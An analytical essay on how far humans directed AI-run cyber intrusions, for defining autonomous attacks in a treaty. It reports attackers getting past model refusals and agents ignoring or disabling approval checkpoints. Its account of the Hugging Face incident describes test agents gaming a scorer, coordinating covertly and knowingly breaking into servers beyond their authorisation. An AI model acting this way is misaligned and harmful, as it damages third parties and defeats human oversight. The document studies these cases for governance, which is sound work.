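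Other critics doubted that the campaign had worked very well because, according to Just Security, Claude had made up some of the data and credentials it reported stealing. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, GTG-1002 may not be typical of how such groups divide work between humans and AI when they want to stay hidden.

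Anthropic gave the attack's speed as a main reason for believing that the AI worked independently, but its original post overstated that speed. The post said Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day, the company changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The revised rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, but ordinary scripts can easily reach it.

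Anthropic also had a motive to make Claude's abilities sound impressive, since Claude is its own product and it argued in the same report that those abilities made Claude crucial for defence. But it volunteered that few intrusions succeeded and that it saw Claude's false claims as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its account of the stages is fairly credible because it includes unflattering detail and Klein described the same human reviews in his interview. The percentage is less trustworthy because nobody outside the company can check how it was calculated.

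### Campaigns since then

In a later campaign, AI did the planning and a person carried out the steps, the reverse of the arrangement in GTG-1002. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Commercial AI services wrote the tools and drew up step-by-step plans. In one case the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network and asked how to reach further systems.

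The attacker running these plans had limited skills. When a victim's network differed from the plan, the attacker could not work out why an exploit had failed or find a creative alternative, and usually moved on to an easier victim. If we counted who carried out each step, this would be a mostly human campaign. But AWS judges that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team, so that count would leave out the AI's most important contribution.

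The breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 is unusually well documented, because the security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's records. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* reports that a single hacker entered 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 live sessions, and that Claude Code ran about 75 per cent of the remote commands. That is roughly 32 prompts a session, or one for every five commands. Even allowing for the difference between a prompt and an approval, the hacker supervised the AI much more closely than GTG-1002 did, with its four to six decision points per campaign.

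It is less clear how much the hacker contributed through those prompts. Gambit's strategy chief, Curtis Simpson, said the AI had produced thousands of reports "telling the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next", according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. Some prompts may therefore have done little more than pass the AI's own advice back to it. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that examined the intrusion into a municipal water utility, likewise describes Claude as the primary technical executor.

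The hacker had to get around refusals. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude at first warned that the requests looked malicious, then complied. When Claude stopped being helpful, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. GTG-1002's operators had also worked around refusals, by claiming to be doing defensive testing. This work was necessary only because the developer trained the model to refuse. Someone using a model without such training could skip it, so it should not count as evidence that the model needs a person to carry out an attack.

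Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, adds several cases from December 2025 to August 2026. None of the intrusions involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so they show what attackers could do with models somewhat behind the frontier. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the humans as often overseeing the work rather than carrying it out themselves, but their role varied more across the cases than this summary suggests.

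GTG-20006, an espionage campaign that Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A person made each targeting decision, while Claude ran commands on victims' networks and gathered data. The group left it entirely to AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until it escaped detection. The operators mostly stepped in to refine the instructions for these workflows. A single grade of autonomy would therefore describe the campaign poorly, because people closely directed the choice of victims but gave almost no direction when the malware was detected.

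Anthropic puts three other campaigns at the autonomous end of its range. In these, agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little human input. In GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters gave AI a general goal, such as finding something useful to do with a stolen password. The AI examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran its own scripts, and kept trying until it had finished. The operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

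GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, used a framework of agents against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, used agents in two ways at the same time. In one, the operator kept a file for each target that set the limits of the work. In the other, agents found and exploited weaknesses in web applications without supervision. A follow-on campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to reach it. Whether GTG-50020 counts as an attack "without humans" depends on whether the drafter applies the rule to the whole campaign or to each intrusion within it. Judging each intrusion separately seems better, since otherwise an attacker could make an unsupervised break-in exempt by directing another one by hand.

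Some of the AI activity that ran without people in these cases was not an attack. Anthropic's example of activity with "no human in the loop" comes from GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and targeted about fifty organisations. In that example, thirteen agents ran on a schedule, downloading material from public websites and social media. The group also had AI search for software flaws around the clock, rewriting exploits and testing them on copies in a laboratory until they worked. The operators took part in the actual intrusions themselves.

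Anthropic adds that people in all these campaigns were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step. The company gives no overall percentages this time, and no count of how often people intervened.

In the 2026 case with the least visible human direction, the log shows no successful intrusion. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of a session on 7 May because the attacker's agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet. The agent combined the Chinese model DeepSeek with the open-source framework Hermes. The investigators found no human instructions after the initial task. The agent picked a software product with a known flaw and found one vulnerable installation, but the settings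 there blocked the attack. It abandoned that product as not worth more effort, compared ten families of software and chose another. It then found three vulnerable machines, but the attack required a login that it did not have.

Meanwhile, the same operator was attacking other systems by hand. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven more systems. Unit 42 describes the agent's workflow as a functional, end-to-end autonomous capability. That description is generous because the agent never broke in, although Unit 42 may well be right that it would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. The log is also not proof that the operator stayed away. He controlled the agent through Telegram, and it was carrying out one of his Telegram commands when it exposed the files. The session is good evidence that an agent can choose targets and change its plan after a failure,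 two things that GTG-1002's operators did not leave to Claude alone.

The table compares the campaigns. "Not reported" means that investigators have not published the information, so a person may still have played that role.

| Case | Who set the target | Approvals | AI share claimed | Who repaired failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion (2025) | Operator set goals and priorities; Claude's scans found candidates | Apparently none; confirmation prompts off in a simulated summary | No percentage; "end-to-end", according to Klein | Claude, at least sometimes at the operator's request |
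| GTG-1002, espionage (2025) | Operators | Before exploitation, some or all use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data | 80–90% of tactical work | Operators checked results and could send Claude back; no full breakdown |
| Mexican agencies (2025–26) | Hacker chose the agencies; AI suggested internal targets | Not reported; 1,088 prompts | About 75% of remote commands, by Claude Code | Hacker dealt with refusals; technical repairs not reported |
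| Firewall campaign (2026) | Attacker, opportunistically, using mass scans | Not applicable; a person ran the tools | None | Often nobody; attacker moved on |
| GTG-20006, espionage (2026) | A person, for each target | Not reported | None | AI rebuilt detected malware; operators refined the workflows |
| GTG-50014, extortion (2026) | Operators, often with only a general goal | Not reported | "Nearly all" of one data theft | Mostly AI, which kept trying until it finished |
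| GTG-50020, AI companies and others (2026) | Operator | None reported in the unsupervised arrangement | None | Not reported |
| GTG-50029, hacktivism (2026) | Hacktivist | Not reported | None | Claude helped debug an exploit; otherwise not reported |
| GTG-10007, espionage (2026) | Operators set the scope; AI searches expanded the list | Not reported; operators took part in intrusions | None | AI in laboratory work; not reported for intrusions |
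| DeepSeek agent session (2026) | AI, after an initial human task | None found | No percentage; no later human input found | AI changed its plan, but never got in |

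## Human approval at checkpoints

At an approval checkpoint, the agent reports what it has found and what it proposes to do next. The operation then waits for a person to approve, change or refuse the proposal. The orchestration framework can enforce the wait by withholding the next task until someone replies. Alternatively, the operator can instruct the model to ask first, but then the wait depends on the model following that instruction.

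OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that agents do not always wait for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In office tasks designed to be tricky, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38 to 7.4 per cent, and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only automated messages in reply, and carried on. An agent with enough access can also remove a checkpoint. In another simulation, a user wanted a coding assistant to run every hour, and Astra set one up and switched off approval of the assistant's individual actions without asking. So a request for permission in an attacker's log does not show that anyone granted it, or that the operation waited for an answer.

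### Approving actions, approving stages and watching

The strictest arrangement on paper, and Claude Code's default, requires a person to approve every action. This gives the person many chances to refuse, but they may get so many requests that they stop reading them. The hacker who broke into Mexican government agencies ran 5,317 commands through AI. At ten seconds each, approving them individually would have taken almost 15 hours. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that seek approval, and warns that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the inattention to get risky actions approved.

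GTG-1002's operators approved stages of the operation rather than individual actions. Each approval covered everything Claude did until the next checkpoint, including actions nobody had foreseen. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) would put such a system at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. At Level 2 the AI carries out parts of the work independently but needs approval at critical decision points, while at Level 3 it does the whole job with "minimal or no human intervention". In the research surveyed, agents built for attack were more autonomous than agents built for defence, which often have to wait for a human. This is probably because a defender's agent works on systems its owner needs to keep running, while an attacker has less reason to avoid damaging the target's systems.

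*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an observer level, at which the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot change the agent's course. The agent doesn't wait for approval, so silence counts as consent. The same is true of a checkpoint with a time limit, where the operation proceeds if nobody objects within, say, five minutes. An operator might call that approval, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Watching is also a weak control because these attacks move so quickly. At the peak of GTG-1002, Claude often made several requests a second, so a watcher who took a minute to spot a mistake would have been more than a hundred requests too late.

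### What makes an approval count

An approval counts as human direction only if the person understands the proposal and has the time and authority to refuse it, and the system waits for the answer. Refusals are good evidence that these conditions hold, but they aren't required, since a careful reviewer who receives only sound proposals will approve them all.

Investigators cannot observe understanding directly. They can measure several things that bear on it, though none is conclusive alone.

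| Measure | Sign of a real check | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Long enough to read the agent's report and think about it | The log shows how long the operation waited, not what the person was doing |
| Refusal rate | The person turns down some proposals | The proposals may all have been good, or the person may have refused for unrelated reasons |
| Edits | The person changes the target, method or limits before approving | The change may have been the AI's own suggestion |
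| Silence | The operation stops until someone answers | A standing instruction may answer "yes" automatically |

A refusal rate means little for a single campaign because the operators make so few decisions, only four to six by Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. Someone who refuses one proposal in ten would still approve five in a row 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). If 30 targets required five decisions each, an absence of refusals across all 150 would suggest a true refusal rate below about 2 per cent. However, most of the 30 or so intrusions failed, so the operators probably faced fewer decisions than that.

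A person's response to bad proposals is a better sign of whether they are really reviewing them. In an evaluation, testers can plant bad proposals and count how many the reviewer catches. In GTG-1002, Claude's false claims about credentials and discoveries provided a similar test. Catching these errors at the checkpoints would show that the operators were really checking, while authorising the use of passwords that had never worked would suggest they were not. Anthropic presumably has some of the records needed to tell which happened, but it has not published a comparison of Claude's false claims with the operators' decisions.

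### The but-for test

A reviewer can pay close attention and still make no difference to the outcome. Lawyers address a similar problem with the but-for test, asking whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. For an intrusion, the equivalent question is whether it would still have succeeded without the human contribution.

One can test whether a human approval contributed to an attack by supposing that software that always answers "yes" had replaced the person. If the attack would have gone the same way, the approval added nothing to it. Removing the person but keeping the checkpoint is not a useful test, because the operation would wait forever and the attack would fail. Every approval would then count as indispensable, including one from somebody who presses Enter without looking.

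Starting an operation is different from approving it at a checkpoint. Klein told CyberScoop that an operator would enter a target and then click a button. Software could click the button, but an automatic "yes" could not choose the target.

In GTG-1002's worked example, Claude had already tested its exploit on the victim before anyone approved the break-in, so an automatic "yes" would almost certainly have produced the same break-in a few minutes sooner. The effect of approving stolen credentials is harder to judge, because Claude was sometimes wrong about which ones worked, and a person who noticed could have prevented some failed logins that might have alerted the victim. A person approved the final choice of data after Claude had downloaded the results, too late to affect whether the intrusion succeeded.

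This assumes that the operators said "yes". SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes Klein's examples of their replies: "Yes, continue," "Don't continue," and "Are you sure about that?" The second suggests that they refused at least occasionally. The third may have made Claude recheck a false claim, although a script could ask the same question every time. Klein did not say how common each reply was, and Anthropic's full report gives no refusal rate. It does give review times for two approvals, which work out to between half a minute and ten minutes per hour of Claude's work. The published evidence doesn't show whether the approvals changed anything.

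Anthropic says the attackers also had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, which an automatic "yes" could not have done. If they tried out credentials or checked the stolen data themselves, they may have done work that the attack needed. A second AI model might have been able to do this instead. OpenAI already has one model review certain commands from Codex, its coding agent, and block those that look unsafe, so a checkpoint does not need a human. Only a test could show whether a second model would have caught Claude's errors as well as the attackers did.

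### A precedent in data-protection law

European law has dealt with a version of this problem since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal can. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer decides.

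The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data-protection authorities, warned in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if it is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a person weighs the computer's recommendation with other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

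Later guidance pays more attention to working conditions. EDPS (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions, as opposed to a formality. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes one of the supervisor's examples. Advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often kept them from using it. Requiring only that someone have the power to refuse would therefore show little about whether anyone could use it. The regulatory document *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that the meaning of meaningful intervention "has not yet been fully defined".

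The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then turned down. The lender had the final word, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the agency could say that the lender had decided, while the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

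The judgment's test depends on how far the score determines the outcome, not on how hard the bank's staff thought about it, which makes it useful for intrusions. If GTG-1002's operators followed Claude's recommendations in almost every case, those recommendations were in effect the decisions, however long the operators spent reading them, but this would not be so if they rejected a third. Applying the test would require the refusal rate, which Anthropic left out. The threshold would still be unclear, because the judgment's "strongly" is almost as vague as the AI companies' "minimal".

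The analogy fails because the human serves a different purpose in each case. Article 22 calls for a person in order to protect whoever the decision affects, and the EDPS definition of effective oversight likewise requires a positive effect, such as preventing harm. An attacker who reviews every stage carefully makes decisions that better serve the attacker's own goals, and probably does more damage. Such a review could easily meet the regulators' tests of authority, competence and influence, and it would make the attack less autonomous but would not reduce the danger.

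The law also relies on records that attackers will not produce. The Working Party tells companies to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. An attacker has no such duty, and could delete the records or stage meaningless approvals. A trigger based on the European standard would need a rule for cases with no records. The GDPR makes the company responsible for ensuring that human review is real. By the same logic, investigators would disregard any approval that nobody could document. That would count some closely supervised attacks as autonomous, but the alternative is to accept an attacker's or developer's unsupported word.

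### Whether a real veto defeats autonomy

If complete records showed that the operators understood each proposal and could have refused it, some people would say that the intrusion was not autonomous. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* concluded that GTG-1002 "wasn't quite autonomous", noting that humans still gave direction at critical points. Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace likewise told SecureWorld that it was not a fully autonomous attack.

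A good argument for this view is that a real veto preserves some of the human restraint and slowness that have held cyberattacks back. How much it slows an attacker depends on how long the reviews take. If each decision took as long as those in Anthropic's examples, the four to six in a campaign would take between 8 minutes and 2 hours in total. An operator working from nine to six, as GTG-1002's mostly did, could then supervise between 4 and 67 campaigns a day, so the reviews could be anything from a serious constraint to hardly any constraint at all.

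The opposing view is that a veto is irrelevant if the model could have continued alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails to until its user gives "a simple approval". A company's safety framework might rate the first as more dangerous, even though the two agents pose similar risks.

For a trigger that halts training, the second view is more convincing, because the halt applies to the model, and whoever obtains the model next can leave out the veto. The first view is better for deciding who is responsible, because a government whose officers approved every stage of an attack could not plausibly blame the AI. But the second view assumes that the model could have continued alone, which needs to be tested. Testers can do this by automating the approvals. Investigators of a real attack can ask whether a person changed or rejected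 something, and whether the intrusion would have failed without that intervention. An approval should count as human direction if both are true, but not if it was just an unedited "yes".

By that standard, the human approval to break in that Anthropic described in GTG-1002 would probably not count against autonomy, but the validation of Claude's findings might. The agents in GTG-50020 succeeded without supervision, which is some evidence that the checkpoints were optional. But they attacked different targets and probably used newer models, so this does not prove that the Claude of September 2025 could have managed without its operators.

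## Who chooses the target and the goal

A person who starts an AI-run intrusion may name one company, describe a kind of victim or ask the AI only to get money. The AI does more of the targeting when the instruction is vaguer. In 2026, AI agents also attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

| What the person specifies | What the person still decides | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
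| A named organisation, such as one bank | Who the victim is, and usually what to take | Which machines, accounts and data inside the bank to go after |
| A category, such as "banks in one country" | What kind of victim to attack | Also which banks, how many, and when to give up on one |
| A purpose, such as "raise money" | What the attack is for | Also what kind of victim, and whether to steal or extort |
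| No attack | Some unrelated task, or a test on a practice target | Also whether to attack anyone real |

Real cases do not always fit one row, because the victim and the goal can vary separately. The extortionists in GTG-50014 sometimes gave the AI a stolen password, which determined whose systems it would enter, and left it to find something useful to do there. An instruction to raise money might not lead to a crime, so it counts as an attack instruction only if the person meant or expected a break-in.

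An investigator could place a real attack in the table by counting the organisations that fit the last human instruction before the AI approached the victim. "This bank" fits one, "banks in one country" might fit a few hundred, and "raise money" fits almost any organisation with something worth stealing. The investigator should also ask where a name came from, because someone who pastes in a list of every bank in the country has named all the victims but chosen only a category.

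An AI still has a lot to choose after its operators name a target. In one of GTG-1002's few successful intrusions, the operators chose the organisation, and Claude mapped its internal network and identified the valuable systems, including databases. Anthropic reports that Claude also catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints in other targets' systems.

### Whether naming the victim disqualifies an attack

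The case for disqualifying attacks whose targets a human chose starts with the human's ability to hold back. Choosing the victim is the decision that matters most to that victim, and an operator unwilling to attack hospitals can leave them out. Human targeting also limits scale, since the operator must make another decision for each new victim. And in ordinary speech it is odd to say that an attack happened "without humans" when a human ordered it against a particular company.

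If naming the victim disqualifies an attack, hardly any deliberate attack would count as autonomous. Spies want particular secrets, and even a criminal with no particular victim in mind wants money. If every such wish counted as human direction, only accidents and AI systems acting for themselves would qualify. Drafters could let the operator specify a purpose or a category of target but not a name. Then whether the same model's break-in at the same bank counted would depend on whether the operator had typed "a bank" or the bank's name.

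Choosing a victim is also poor evidence of skill. The Morris worm found its own victims in 1988, and anyone can get a list of banks from a search engine. The difficult part is breaking in and finding what is valuable. If a human could name the target without disqualifying the attack, an intrusion in which an AI worked for weeks from a one-line order would count as autonomous. That seems right for a rule about what models can do, though the person who gave the order would still be responsible for the crime.

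An instruction can name the target and also give the AI part of the plan, as in "Attack this bank through the payroll server, using this employee's account." Testers can check how much such details help by giving an agent only the names of several practice organisations with similar defences. If it gets into them about as often as it does with detailed instructions, the details contributed little. An investigator of a real attack would have to read the operator's messages for hints to the AI about where to look.

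The drawback of this approach is that nearly every AI-run intrusion would pass the targeting condition, so whether one counts as autonomous would depend mostly on the other three parts of human direction. Targeting would still matter for scale, since a one-sentence instruction to attack banks could start hundreds of attacks. A treaty could reasonably require less proof of harm when the AI chooses the victims.

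### The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

The US military has defined autonomous weapons by targeting since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not govern intrusions. It is still a useful model because the Pentagon also had to define autonomy for systems that a person always decides to launch.

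The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Only what happens after activation matters, so a weapon can be autonomous even though a human had a goal in launching it. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the rest of the definition, which includes weapons that a supervisor can watch and override, provided they can select and engage targets without more input.

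A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a particular formation of enemy tanks as one of the directive's examples of such a group. A class as broad as "any armored vehicle" probably isn't specific enough, but the Pentagon does not say how narrow a group must be. In the article's hypothetical, drones are sent after a tank formation that scatters before they arrive, and it is unclear whether they may then hunt for the individual tanks. An agent sent to attack a bank could raise the same problem if it first broke into the bank's software supplier, which the operator had not selected.

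Under this definition, an AI-run intrusion against a named organisation would be semi-autonomous, and one against a category of targets would probably be autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is a close parallel to the second case because it searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous, even though a person decides to send it.

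If a treaty borrows the definition, its drafters should restore the word "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 directive said "human operator" and the 2023 version dropped "human". The Pentagon presumably still means a person, but AI agents can give one another targets. If a treaty said only "operator", someone could argue that one agent had directed the others.

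### What counts as a target in GTG-1002

Whether GTG-1002 meets the Pentagon's definition depends on what "target" means. If it means an organisation, the campaign would be semi-autonomous, because the operators selected every target and a company's network is roughly comparable to a particular formation of tanks. If it means a machine, the campaign would be autonomous between approval checkpoints, because Claude selected many of the targets itself. Anthropic describes the movement through victims' networks as "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure".

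Anthropic's report uses "target" in more than one sense. Human operators selected the "targets" at the start, meaning the organisations to attack, and at the end they approved the "final exfiltration targets", meaning the data to take. Claude made most of the choices in between.

For a weapon, the important judgement is which formation to attack, because that is when a person can consider whether the attack is lawful. Choosing between tanks in that formation usually requires much less thought. A company's network is less uniform. It may contain thousands of machines, most of them useless to a spy, and an attacker who can't tell a receptionist's laptop from a customer database will not achieve much. The directive's approach is therefore better for deciding who is responsible for an attack, but a trigger for halting training should depend on the choices made inside the network. A treaty could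 use the test of whether the AI selected and entered systems there without a human telling it which ones. GTG-1002 would meet that test for the ordinary systems, though possibly not for the sensitive ones that operators had to authorise.

According to a Just Security article, a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether its users choose to let it act without approval. Some weapons could run a whole mission alone, but their users require a person to approve each strike, as is reportedly the case with Anduril's Altius drones. This conclusion holds for an army's own drones but, as with approval checkpoints, not for a model that someone else obtains.

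### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not yet know whose system it was or, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, which model was behind it. Nothing Hugging Face could see showed whether a person had chosen the target. OpenAI found its connection to the attack on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

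*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

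OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag, as proof of success. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the assigned flaw could not produce the flag, so the task was impossible.

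Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and roughly 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the calculated flags, because it didn't check how agents had obtained them. But the agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that it would check, so they began trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

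Hugging Face became the target gradually. On 9 July, an agent noticed a restricted dataset there containing records of another model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, a different agent found working credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack. In all, about 700 agents took part.

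According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because something outside the attack shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

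No agent seems to have chosen a victim at the start. One was trying to get a file, another found a way in, and the attack continued because it was going well. An investigator would have trouble identifying when the target was selected. The agents received plenty of direction, but it came from other agents. One handed out hundreds of assignments on the board, and others coordinated the attack and divided up the work.

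#### Why the agents attacked

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive appeared to be understanding the scorer rather than stealing the answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified understanding or reaching the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so their conclusion corrects the emphasis of Fortune's account more than it contradicts it.

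People had set the goal of passing a test, and the agents had chosen the victim. The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part, and a few had ethical doubts but mostly carried on.

The agents set up something like an approval checkpoint of their own, with no human involved. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed, so the veto affected the attack.

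#### What people had contributed

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack and states that "no human directed" it. That is accurate, but people had done much to make it possible. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to write exploits, given them tools and access to the package store, and turned off safeguards that normally block hacking. They had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. They had also unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks.

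OpenAI staff also had a chance to intervene. On 27 June, a security alert led them to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

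The but-for test is misleading here because it counts human contributions that were not directed at Hugging Face. The attack would not have happened without the exploit-writing tasks and the tools, but testers who give an agent a practice target have not chosen the real company it attacks instead. The test should therefore cover only human contributions to the attack on that victim, such as naming it or helping the agents get in.

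Agents evidently did not need an exploit-writing task to start using access that nobody had given them. An incident from May partly answers the objection that agents told to hack something are not really acting without an attack instruction. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not reach. It tried to exploit the package store to get to the internet, although its task had nothing to do with security. The attempt failed, and the system belonged to OpenAI, so the incident was much smaller than the July attack. A few days later, an agent looking for a protein database used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it.

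### Other incidents during tests

The July attack also reached organisations other than Hugging Face. The agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from there. They used someone's account on another service to store stolen credentials and other material. The agents used these victims only to reach something else. A rule that counted only the final target would leave these victims out, even though they also had intruders in their systems.

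Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI treats other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, as separate from this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. This total does not measure the number of unintended attacks, because an agent that makes up a result has not necessarily broken into anything. But it does suggest that the disposition behind the July attack is not limited to one model.

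### Whether an unintended attack should halt training

Most autonomous-attack triggers seem to be written for cases with a deliberate attacker. OpenAI's attack branch of the Critical threshold, for instance, describes a model given "only a high level desired goal". Someone at OpenAI wanted the agents to pass a test, but nobody wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Read very literally, the condition would exclude a model that attacks without anyone giving it that goal, which can't be what anyone intended.

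A better argument for treating unintended attacks separately is that they reveal a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, whereas deliberate attacks mostly reveal its abilities. Developers may be able to change the tendencies without reducing the abilities. After the incident, OpenAI tested whether models given very hard exploit tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. It reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra, a more capable model, in none. If that result holds outside the test, the remedy for unintended attacks might be more training, which a halt would prevent.

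A trigger that covered accidents might also discourage testing. OpenAI turned off the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, as a careful developer should. A developer that tested less would have fewer accidents to report, so any treaty that counts accidents during tests would have to require the tests too.

Despite these objections, the attack is good evidence that AI can choose a real target and break into it without human direction. Agents that broke into a real company without being told to could presumably have done it on command, at least with the same safeguards off. The attack does not prove that one agent could have done it alone, since hundreds worked together with large computing budgets. It also doesn't establish how well defended Hugging Face was, which the conditions on harm and difficulty would have to cover.

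OpenAI's response shows that existing thresholds handle such a case awkwardly. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that drove a real attack. On 1 September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model had apparently never received the rating that would have required a halt.

The Pentagon's directive treats "unintended engagements" as failures that designers must make less likely. A weapon that cannot complete its mission as its commander intends must stop or ask for more input. This is sensible for an army that has already decided to own the weapon and wants it to work properly. But a treaty meant to stop AI from escaping human control cannot treat such failures as mere malfunctions, because they are part of what it exists to prevent.

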